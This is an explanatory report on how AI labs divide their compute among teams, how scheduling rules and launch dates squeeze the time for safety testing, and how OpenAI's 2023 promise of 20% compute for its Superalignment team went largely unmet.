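# How AI labs' internal compute allocation shapes the timing of training runs and the time for safety testing

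## How an AI lab divides its chips and how this sets the calendar

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and run their models on accelerators, which are processors built for AI work. These include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Compute is the work these chips can do in a given time. Engineers usually measure it in chip-hours (100 chips running for 10 hours make 1,000 chip-hours). Teams want more compute than their lab has, so managers ration it. They decide which teams get how many chips, for how long, and whose job gives way when two jobs need the same machines. Those decisions help determine when a new model can start training. They also affect safety testing, because tests for dangerous abilities need chips too, and because a lab that finishes training late but keeps its promised launch date has fewer days left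 for testing.

The research institute Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, about 17 times its capacity two years earlier. The H100 is a GPU that the industry uses as a unit of measure. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

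This growth has not ended the shortage. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that customer demand exceeds its compute and that it had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Supply in any given month is therefore nearly fixed. A lab can rent more at short notice, but Anthropic says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than the long-term kind (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). It spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026), about half of its total compute and infrastructure bill of nearly $10 billion (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

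### What the chips are for

Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running finished models to answer questions and carry out tasks, and demand for it rises and falls by the hour. A large training run produces or improves a model and occupies thousands of chips at once for weeks or months. Researchers try out ideas in small experiments before anyone commits the big cluster. Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended and to notice when they don't. Safety evaluations test whether a particular model can do dangerous things or behaves in unwanted ways. A lab's staff also use its models in their work, which draws on the same pool of chips.

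Spending figures suggest that large training runs use only part of the compute left after serving customers. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI spent its compute budget in 2024, when the company rented nearly all its chips. Press reports on documents shown to investors gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that the accounts spread over several years. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. It then combined research with training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes the two. This gave about $5 billion for research and development (R&D) and about $2 billion for inference.

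Epoch next estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it used estimates of the number of arithmetic operations in training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the total for all the final runs at roughly $500 million, or a tenth of R&D compute spending. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, generating artificial training data and other R&D work.

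These numbers are two years old and rough. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. But the main finding would hold even with a good deal of error. The GPT-4.5 run would have cost about $1.2 billion if every input were at its high end, still under a quarter of the R&D total.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had to publish their R&D compute spending before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Three companies with wide error bars are too few to establish a general rule. Denain and Wu also warn that spending differs from computation performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs or after a crash. This hardly weakens the point about the calendar, because other teams can't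 use a chip that one team holds while it repairs a failed experiment.

The balance between R&D and customers has shifted since 2024, in different directions at different labs. Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly even. Accounts reported by TechSpot might suggest a tilt towards R&D, since OpenAI's R&D spending with Microsoft was $10.59 billion that year and its total cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, but neither figure measures compute alone. The newest breakdown is for Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to the company's models cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, for training, research and internal use.

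None of these breakdowns has a line for safety research or safety evaluations. Both are part of R&D, and an outsider cannot tell from the totals whether they take a tenth of it or a thousandth. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. OpenAI did once promise 20% for safety.

### The rules that divide the pool

Managers and the people who design schedulers, the programs that assign jobs to chips, rely on a few rules. The examples in this table are invented.

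| Rule | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A plan that divides the lab's expected compute among teams for a period; each team's share is its allocation | The evaluation team gets 300,000 chip-hours for the quarter. |
| Quota | A cap on how many chips a team may hold at one time | The evaluation team may hold 100 chips, even in a week when 500 stand idle. |
| Reservation | Chips set aside for one job or team, whether or not they are in use | The lab keeps 8,000 chips empty over the weekend for a training run that starts on Monday. |
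| Priority | A ranking that decides which waiting job gets free chips first | A repair to a customer product gets the next 200 free chips, ahead of an experiment that has waited three days. |
| Preemption | Stopping a running job so that one of higher priority can use its chips | Customers arrive at nine in the morning, and the scheduler stops an experiment to serve them. |
| Lapse | The loss of an allocation that a team has not used by the end of its period | A team with 40,000 chip-hours left on 31 March has none of them on 1 April. |
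| Carry-over | A rule that lets a team claim an unused allocation in a later period | The same team may spend its 40,000 chip-hours between April and June. |
| Recall | Taking chips back from a team before its period or project ends | In week six of a twelve-week project, the lab takes half the team's chips for an overdue training run. |

A quota limits how fast a team can work, so the team may be unable to do all the work its allocation allows. The evaluation team in the table has an allocation of 300,000 chip-hours for the quarter, but its quota of 100 chips, running day and night for 90 days, provides only 216,000. Under a lapse rule, the team loses the other 84,000. Under carry-over, it may claim them next quarter, but the same quota will still limit how many chip-hours it can use.

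Reservations exist because a large run needs all its chips together, while earlier jobs release theirs a few at a time, so the chips that come free early have to wait for the rest. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) replayed records of past jobs through a simulated cluster that had to set aside more than 1,200 nodes (a node is a server, typically with several chips) for a planned training run. The share of nodes with a job on them fell from 90% to below half as the start of the run approached. The paper's scheduler limits this waste by predicting how long each waiting job will last and letting short ones onto the reserved nodes. Any job still there when the large run is ready to start must be removed by hand.

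Safety evaluations could benefit from such gaps, at least if they can be split into short jobs. Some schedulers favour short jobs with modest needs so strongly that large ones may queue for a very long time, according to *Two-Layer Evolutionary Scheduling for Machine Learning Jobs in Multi-Cluster Environments* (2026). But user priority can cancel that advantage. The paper's scheduling problem weights each job's queue time by its user's priority, so a day's wait counts for little when the team has low priority.

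Quotas may change over time. *GFS* (2025) describes a scheduler for a production cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. It forecasts high-priority users' demand for chips and adjusts the quota for low-priority jobs to fit, while guaranteeing those jobs a certain running time. This raised the share of GPUs assigned to jobs by up to 22.8%, but it means that a low-priority team's quota depends on how many chips other users are expected to need. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) proves that in a shared cluster with quotas and preemption, some waiting jobs have no finite upper bound on their wait, so a team with such a job cannot promise a completion date. The leading labs have said little about whether their evaluation teams have low-priority quotas of this kind.

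Managers are under commercial pressure to keep chips busy, which makes lapse and recall attractive to them. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a minimum payment whether or not it uses the compute (Reuters, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*), so an idle reserved chip costs as much as a working one.

### From the request for chips to the release

To train a new model, a research team requests a number of chips for a number of weeks, and somebody weighs this against the other requests. Labs differ in who decides. Google has replaced tradable credits with central priorities, while OpenAI works with quarterly budgets. A team that misses a budget round may have to wait for the next one, and if its old allocation lapses in the meantime, it starts again with no chips.

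Experiments follow, including what Epoch calls derisking runs, which prepare for the final run. At this stage, quotas and priorities cause most of the delays. If the choice between two designs depends on one experiment, and that experiment is delayed three days for lack of chips, the final run is delayed three days too.

Then the lab has to assemble the cluster. If the lab hasn't reserved chips, the team waits until enough come free or managers recall them from other projects. Even if it has, a surge in customer demand can take away some of the reserved chips before the run begins. The chips also have to suit the job, since one kind cannot always replace another.

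Preemption, recall and hardware failure can all lengthen a training run. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic used some of its Trainium chips for training runs in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers returned. The article does not say which models this affected or how long the pauses lasted. A run that has its chips for only 12 hours a day takes twice as many days as one that has them full time.

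The test window opens when training produces a model fit to test and closes when the lab decides to release the model or use it internally. During this window, the evaluation team's quota determines how fast it can test, its priority determines its place in the queue, and preemption can interrupt a test. Lapse can be especially harmful here. If the team saves its allocation for a model due in March, and the allocation expires before the model arrives in April, the team loses it through no fault of its own. A reservation would protect the team better, but the reserved chips would sit idle until the model arrived, which makes them the obvious ones to recall. Carry-over avoids both problems as long as the lab has free chips when the team claims them.

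Launch preparations compete for the same machines, because customers will start using the model on the day it comes out.

Most of these delays are inferred from how the rules work. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute. A log showing how many days each rule delayed a particular model would be even rarer.

### An invented example: ninety days to launch

In a hypothetical case, a lab plans a 60-day training run and has promised to launch on day 90. This leaves 30 days for safety evaluations, which need 48,000 chip-hours. A quota of 200 chips provides 4,800 chip-hours a day, so the evaluations take 10 days. With 100 chips, they take 20 days. Both fit within the 30 days, so a manager looking at the plan sees no reason to grant the larger quota.

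The run then starts 10 days late, because an earlier job is still using the chips, and failures add another 5 days. Training ends on day 75, leaving 15 days before launch. A testing team with 200 chips still finishes its tests with 5 days to spare. A team with 100 chips completes only 36,000 chip-hours by launch day, three quarters of what the tests need.

In general terms, let *D* be the launch day, *R* the planned length of the run, *L* the days lost, *W* the chip-hours that the tests need and *q* the quota. The tests fit if

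*D* − *R* − *L* ≥ *W* / (24 × *q*)

The left side is the number of days available, and the right side is the number of days the tests take. With 100 chips, the lab can lose 10 days and still have time for the tests. With 200 chips, it can lose 20. The lab actually lost 15 days, so it would need 134 chips to fit the tests in.

| Test quota | Days needed | Launch on day 90, no delay (30 days left) | Launch on day 90, run 15 days late (15 days left) | Launch moved to day 95, run 15 days late (20 days left) |
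|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 chips | 10 | Tests fit | Tests fit | Tests fit |
| 100 chips | 20 | Tests fit | 12,000 chip-hours short | Tests fit |

The tests run out of time only in the case that combines a late run, a fixed launch date and a small quota. If the lab moves the launch to day 95, the team with 100 chips has the 20 days it needs to finish, without any extra chips. Any quota above zero is eventually enough if the lab can move *D* freely, because lost days then delay the launch instead of shortening the test window. If *D* is fixed, the quota determines how many days the test window can lose before the tests no longer fit.

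The missing 12,000 chip-hours are a tiny amount compared with the lab's whole pool. They would cost between $18,000 and $36,000 at the cloud prices that Epoch AI used, and a cluster of 40,000 H100s, Epoch's low figure for GPT-4.5, delivers that many in 18 minutes. Real test programmes may be much larger than this hypothetical one, and few tests would spread evenly over 40,000 chips. Still, one team can run short of compute for two weeks even if the lab owns or rents an enormous amount, because the team's quota does not grow with the pool unless somebody raises it.

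The example leaves out two things. A lab can test unfinished versions of the model while training continues, which leaves less testing for the last days. But people also have to read the results and perhaps repeat a test that gave a strange result. More chips do not shorten that work, so a team that lacks the days for it needs a later date.

Outsiders can't easily judge how firmly labs hold to launch dates. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that more training for GPT-5 would have taken more time, and that OpenAI probably decided against it under strong market pressure. This is Epoch's interpretation, and it concerns training rather than testing. If it is right, a lab pressed for time sometimes cuts training. The invented lab could keep its launch date and give the team with 100 chips the full 20 days by stopping the run on day 70,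 but the model would then have five days less training.

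## Google and the move from tradable credits to central priorities

Until 2023, Google had two AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain. DeepMind, in London, had a fairly top-down structure. Researchers at Google Brain pursued their own ideas with little supervision and bought time on Google's chips with an internal currency. Google merged the labs that year, and its leaders now direct most of the chips to the projects they consider most important.

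Most of what outsiders know about either system comes from former Google employees. Several spoke to Bloomberg in May 2026, and their accounts appear in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*. Another, David Luan, described Brain's market in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. Luan led engineering at OpenAI, then co-led Brain and headed Google's work on large language models for about a year.

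### How Brain's market worked

Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on chips for their jobs, and the price of a chip rose and fell with demand. Two former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, compared the system to the stock market. Teammates could pool their credits to run jobs that none of them could afford alone. Goldie said they also used the credits of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday.

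The sleeping colleague lost nothing if unspent credits expired, since they would have gone to waste anyway. If credits carried over, the colleague was giving up chips they could have used later. Dai, Goldie and Luan don't mention whether unspent credits carried over, which also determines whether a small team could ever save up for a large run.

Large, long runs are hard to organise with tradable credits. In a hypothetical lab with 10,000 chips, 100 researchers each receive 100 credits a day, and the price of a chip adjusts until all the chips are sold. If everyone spends all their credits, a chip costs one credit a day and each researcher gets 100 chips. A researcher who wants 2,000 chips for 60 days needs the credits of 20 people, and so has to persuade 19 colleagues to run nothing of their own for two months. Borrowing credits from people on holiday would not be enough, because the run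 needs credits continuously until it ends.

The group of 20 also can't be sure what its credits will buy:

| What the other 80 researchers do | Price of one chip for a day | Chips the group of 20 can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Each spends the usual 100 credits | 1.0 credits | 2,000 |
| Half are on holiday and leave their credits unspent | 0.6 credits | 3,333 |
| Each spends 200 credits, half of them saved up for a deadline | 1.8 credits | 1,111 |

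Small experiments can wait for a day when the price is lower, but a run that needs all its 2,000 chips at once stops when the price rises to 1.8.

The last row is possible only if credits carry over. Making them lapse would stop people from saving for deadlines, but also for large runs. With carry-over, five researchers could in principle manage the 60-day run by themselves. The other 95 spend 9,500 credits a day, so the five would have to spend 2,375 a day to get a fifth of the chips, or 142,500 over the whole run. They would earn 30,000 during the run and have to save the other 112,500 beforehand, which would take 225 days without running any jobs.

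Luan recalled that running a giant job at Brain meant convincing "like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work". He gave this as the reason OpenAI built GPT-3, the large language model of 2020, before Google did. While his team at OpenAI was scaling up that model, he worried every day that Google would finish first. Google had the chips and the inventors of the underlying technology, including Noam Shazeer, who already wanted to build a model with a trillion parameters. Luan thinks Google would have won if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

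Luan is a valuable witness because he worked inside both organisations, but he was explaining why his own former team had won, and he saw Brain's market only after he had left OpenAI. He also mixes the effects of the market with those of weak central direction. Brain had no habit of moving people and chips towards the ideas that were working and closing down the rest, which Luan regarded as the main job of a research leader. A lab without leaders who do this would struggle to assemble a giant run under any system of rationing. A leader with enough authority, meanwhile, could have kept the credits for small jobs and still set aside half the chips for Shazeer. The example therefore shows that a market of small, equal holdings makes a large run slow to organise, but not that the market alone explains why Google lost the lead.

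### The merger and the 2024 pause

Google merged Brain and DeepMind to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A year later it moved its remaining model-building teams into the merged lab. One reason, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future*, was that "concentrating compute-intensive model building in one place" would simplify development. Neither Pichai nor the former researchers say when the credits disappeared, so it is only an inference that the merger ended them.

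According to Dai, individual researchers can still draw on a pool of chips, but it shrinks whenever Google trains a large model. He said a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work as a result.

In the invented lab, managers could now give 8,000 chips to one run for 90 days. They don't need anyone's credits, so the run starts as soon as the chips are free. That leaves 2,000 chips, or 20 for each of the 100 researchers. An experiment that needs 3,000 chip-days would have taken 30 days with the 100 chips each researcher had before. If it starts on the same day as the large run, it now takes 102 days, with 20 chips until the run ends and 100 after that. If the managers pause it until the run is over, it takes 120 days. By then, a rival may have published the result, or the question may no longer matter.

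Dai is the only named source for the 2024 pause, and he doesn't say which model caused it or how many projects stopped. He has also founded a company, Elorian, and one of his arguments for startups is that nobody can take their chips away. Google didn't mention the pause in its reply to Bloomberg. It said it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" that allocates compute to "the most important priorities", and that it balances the needs of customers and users with long-term research. This is compatible with Dai's account, since a process that keeps sending chips to the top priorities will sometimes take them from lower-priority projects.

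### Who gets chips now

Former researchers say that getting compute depends on persuading people higher up. Dai said that researchers who want more of it often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because leaders find such requests easier to justify. In the summer of 2025, he photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Gemini couldn't tell, and neither could rival models. He wanted to work on this weakness, but the project did not fit the kind of request leaders favored, and he left after concluding that he would never get enough chips for it at Google.

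Speaking of top labs in general, Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said researchers work on language models partly for the compute and promotions, and partly because "you won't have any accelerators if you don't".

Even people working on Gemini did not always get the compute they wanted. Ioannis Antonoglou, who helped build it, felt that Google gave too little compute to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. He left in 2024. Shazeer had more standing than almost anyone, as Google had paid $2.7 billion that year to bring him back from his own startup. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut its allocation in favour of another project, and that he joined OpenAI soon afterwards. Central allocation could have given Shazeer the half of Google's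 TPUs that Luan would have given him, but Google used it to reduce his team's share. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the other project did with the chips.

Google also offered Goldie more compute to stop her from leaving. She left anyway, and said that her startup, which has raised $335 million, now has about as much compute as Google had offered. She recalled that at Google she had to ask for permission through something like ten layers of management. It is unclear who sits in the top layer. An executive council that divides up the chips would fit these descriptions, but neither Google, in its statement, nor the former researchers mention one. OpenAI works with quarterly budgets, but Google hasn't told Bloomberg how often it allocates compute or what criteria it uses.

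In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in August 2026 that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over running Google DeepMind from Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai. One executive is therefore responsible for training runs, experiments and a product with more than 950 million monthly users, all of which need chips. Google Cloud, which rents chips and models to other companies, is not among his listed responsibilities, so a dispute between the lab and the cloud business presumably goes to Pichai.

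### Competing with paying customers

Google has many such disputes to settle. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher outside Google, told Bloomberg that every TPU at the company "has three suitors". Researchers compete for TPUs with Google's own products, such as search, and with Google Cloud customers, some of whom build rivals to Gemini. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* announced a plan to use up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026.

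In a podcast interview published on 20 October 2026, Pichai said that DeepMind comes first and that Google reserves capacity for the lab's most advanced models even if Google Cloud loses short-term revenue as a result. Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai* notes that he didn't say how much. Cloud revenue still grew 82% year over year to $24.8 billion in the second quarter, and customers had signed contracts for about $514 billion more.

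Google limited the use of its Gemini models by Meta, a paying customer, because demand exceeded capacity, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*. This partly supports Pichai, although the limit may preserve capacity for other customers as much as for researchers.

Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, believe the opposite of what Pichai says. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, they argue that Google Cloud has won the fight for compute and that DeepMind will not return to the front rank. They estimate that Google is selling more than 20% of its TPU shipments between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic. That figure excludes many hundreds of thousands of TPUs that, by their account, Google has committed to rent to Anthropic and Meta over the same period,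 so Google's own teams can't count on all the remaining shipments. Their evidence that the cloud business now has more say over allocation is weaker, because they infer it largely from the change of leadership at DeepMind, and the announcement of that change doesn't mention dividing chips with Google Cloud.

Researchers' complaints don't refute Pichai either. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* points out that Google can put frontier models first and still leave an individual researcher waiting. If DeepMind has first claim on the company's chips and the next Gemini has first claim on DeepMind's, a researcher with an idea for the Gemini after that may get very few.

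Contracts probably make this worse for Google's own teams. Planning for new capacity runs two to three years ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), and Pichai said that today's capacity reflects decisions from 2024. When a training run needs more chips than planned, Google can't buy them quickly, so it has to take them from another user. Kan and colleagues contrast Google, which sells capacity long-term, with Meta and SpaceX, which they say rent out spare capacity but keep the option of recalling it for their own researchers. If Google has given up that option for a large part of its chips, the chips it can still recall at short notice are mostly those its own teams are using. This would explain a source's remark to CNBC that Google divides capacity years in advance among research, products and cloud customers,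 but that priorities can shift with little notice. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* relays the remark but doesn't specify whose priorities shift most often.

### What each system does to a schedule

Central priorities are faster for the largest runs, because a manager can assign in one decision the compute that an organiser at Brain had to collect from 20 colleagues. But a wrong decision at the top affects every team at once. Google promised in May 2026 to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month, missed that date and another in July, and still hadn't released the model in August. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said the company had failed to prioritise coding abilities, a complaint about the leaders' choices rather than a shortage of chips. One of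 them added that Google usually responds to a failing project with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities", which then disrupts other teams' schedules.

It is harder to judge which system is more predictable. Brain's researchers knew how many credits they had, but not how many chips those credits would buy the next week. Under central priorities, a team may receive a firm promise of chips and then lose them to a larger project. Losing promised chips is probably worse for a short experiment, because a high credit price may delay it by a few days, while the 2024 pause lasted about three months.

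Under the credit system, researchers without a sponsor could try a small idea without asking anyone, as long as they had enough credits for the chips. Now they depend on a shared pool of chips that shrinks during large runs, or on a manager who sees a use for the idea in the next Gemini.

These accounts concern research in general, and none reports that Google delayed a safety test for lack of chips. A safety team that relied on the shared pool would lose chips to a large run as other researchers do, but neither Google nor its former researchers say whether safety teams rely on that pool or have their own chips.

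## OpenAI's quarterly budgets and its promise of 20% for safety

Outsiders know more about a safety team's compute at OpenAI than at Google. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling future AI systems and created a team to lead that work. It disbanded the team ten months later, and people close to the team told reporters that the team had received far less than promised.

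### Who divides the chips, and how often

In 2024, OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, a team could ask for GPUs beyond the budget, which the company called a flex request. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, describes this process based on accounts from half a dozen people who knew the safety team's work. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

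A refused flex request can delay an experiment by most of a quarter. For example, a researcher might have an idea two weeks after the budget meeting and need 200 more chips to try it. If managers grant the request, the experiment can start that week. If they refuse, the researcher has to take chips from the team's other experiments or wait 11 weeks for the next meeting, when managers may refuse again. An evaluation team could be worse off, because a model that turns out to need extra tests may launch before the next meeting.

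Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that the company allocates chips at three levels. Senior leaders split the chips between research and products, the heads of research divide the research share, and a small team moves chips between projects. The small team can presumably reassign chips from a finished experiment on its own, but a researcher who needs chips that serve ChatGPT has to convince the senior leaders.

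The split between research and products also affects launch dates. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in 2025 that the company regularly delays new features or models because it lacks compute, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI to Spend $100 Billion on Backup Servers for AI Breakthroughs*. Friar did not mention testing. Such delays could give safety testers more time, but the shortage may also leave them with fewer chips.

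In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview on the Core Memory podcast, chief research officer Mark Chen said that he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki manage the research share of compute by ranking about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one to two months. He said they use the allocation to show the 500 people in research what the priorities are. Researchers still try to get GPUs through what he called "backroom deals", so the official ranking may not fully determine who gets chips.

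If chips move after each ranking, a team that loses out has another chance within two months, rather than three under the quarterly budget. Chen didn't say whether the ranking has replaced that budget. OpenAI may well use both, with a quarterly plan that the two men adjust during the quarter.

*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, describes how researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". The name recalls Google Brain's currency, but these credits depend on an executive's approval, and the report doesn't mention any trading. Several people close to OpenAI said that researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused, or received too little compute to find out whether their ideas worked. A grant that is too small may be worse than a refusal, because it uses computing time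 without producing an answer.

Senior researchers did not always get the compute they wanted. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data. People close to him said that leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, who believed more in the existing approach. Tworek left in January 2026.

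Chen denied that OpenAI was turning away from long-term research, which he said still accounts for "the majority of our compute and investment". This is hard to take literally, because OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and customers in 2025, and long-term research would have needed nearly all of the R&D half to reach a majority. Chen may have meant the majority of research compute. He may also count much of the work on language models as long-term research, in which case he and his critics disagree more about what counts as long-term research than about how OpenAI allocates its compute.

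OpenAI has since narrowed its priorities further. By the time Brockman spoke to Kantrowitz in 2026 (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), the company had shut down its video generation. Brockman said it was very hard to keep developing two different kinds of model with limited compute. OpenAI was prioritizing two applications, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and he expected to have too little compute even for those. He said the pain of deciding how to allocate compute "goes up, not down, over time".

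In the newest account, the Latent Space interview *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (June 2026), Chen said he was trying to make allocation "a little bit more directive". Each of the main research organisations gets large amounts of compute for three to five big bets. Managers also get flexible pools of compute, which they can give to projects they believe in or use to adjust the allocations from above.

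These pools might remove some of the delays that flex requests caused in 2024, because a manager can approve a small experiment without asking an executive. A safety project that is too big for the pool still has to be chosen as one of the few bets. Chen named three organisations, which handle pre-training (which gives a model its general knowledge), reinforcement learning (which teaches it to reason), and alignment and post-training. If each has only three to five bets, a large alignment project has to compete with post-training work that OpenAI needs for its next product.

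### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported Leike's comment that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

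The size of OpenAI's 20% promise depends on how one reads its wording. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth.

In the table, the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 do 100 units of work a year, and its fleet doubles every year, to 200, 400 and then 800 units. The first row shows what many people took the promise to mean, although that reading leaves out the words "to date".

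| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of the fleet in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the whole fleet each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.8% |

The totals of 80 and 20 come from two readings of "compute" in the sentence. If OpenAI promised a fifth of its chips, those chips do 20 units of work every year, or 80 over four years. If it promised a fifth of a fixed amount of work, such as a contract for a certain number of chip-hours, the total is 20 units. OpenAI also didn't explain whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

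Even if OpenAI gives the team the same number of chips every year, the team's share shrinks as OpenAI adds chips that the promise doesn't cover. Twenty units are 20% of a fleet with a capacity of 100 units, but only 2.5% of one with 800. OpenAI's actual fleet grew faster than the one in this example, by a factor of about 17 over 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate. If we use the capacity at the end of 2023 as a stand-in for the compute OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, 20 units would be about 1.2% of the fleet at the end of 2025, and 5 units would be about 0.3%.

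The New Yorker valued the fifth of its compute that OpenAI promised for safety in 2023 at potentially more than a billion dollars. OpenAI has since signed far larger contracts. In a letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, along with at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia.

Leaving most of the compute until the fourth year could be in good faith. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work, which would take more chips later on. But OpenAI also wanted to solve the core technical problems within the same four years, and the team first had to develop a training method, check the resulting model and test the whole process. Without the chips for those early steps,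 the team might never have an automated researcher to run on the compute that arrives in year four.

Few readers noticed that the promise applied to a fixed stock of compute. In 2023 the South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which omits the words "to date" and can be read as a share of everything the company would obtain by 2027. In 2026 The Next Web described it as 20% of the company's compute. If the fleet doubles every year, that version amounts to 15 times as much compute as the smallest one in the table.

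### What the team received

All of Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Its compute came from the regular quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

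In December 2023, the team published research describing experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. The refusals held back research on future systems, but neither Kahn nor his sources link them to a shortened safety test of a particular model.

Leike publicly confirmed part of this when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the work had become harder over the previous few months. Five sources agreed and said the deterioration began in November 2023. That month, OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips.

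Another source disagreed, saying the problems had existed from the beginning. Both accounts can be partly right, since a team already short of chips can lose more of them. If the shortage began in July 2023, OpenAI announced the 20% without ever budgeting for it. If the team had enough chips until November, its allocation depended on one person's standing, and the public promise did little to protect it once he was gone.

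Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more precise figure in a 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, reporting that the team had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. The estimate came from four people who worked on the team or closely with it, according to the passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the profile. Kahn's article two years earlier also mentions "1% or 2%", but Kahn's source was only giving an example of how OpenAI might spread out the compute. Because the team was small, some of the New Yorker's four sources may also be among Kahn's six, so the two reports may not have ten separate sources.

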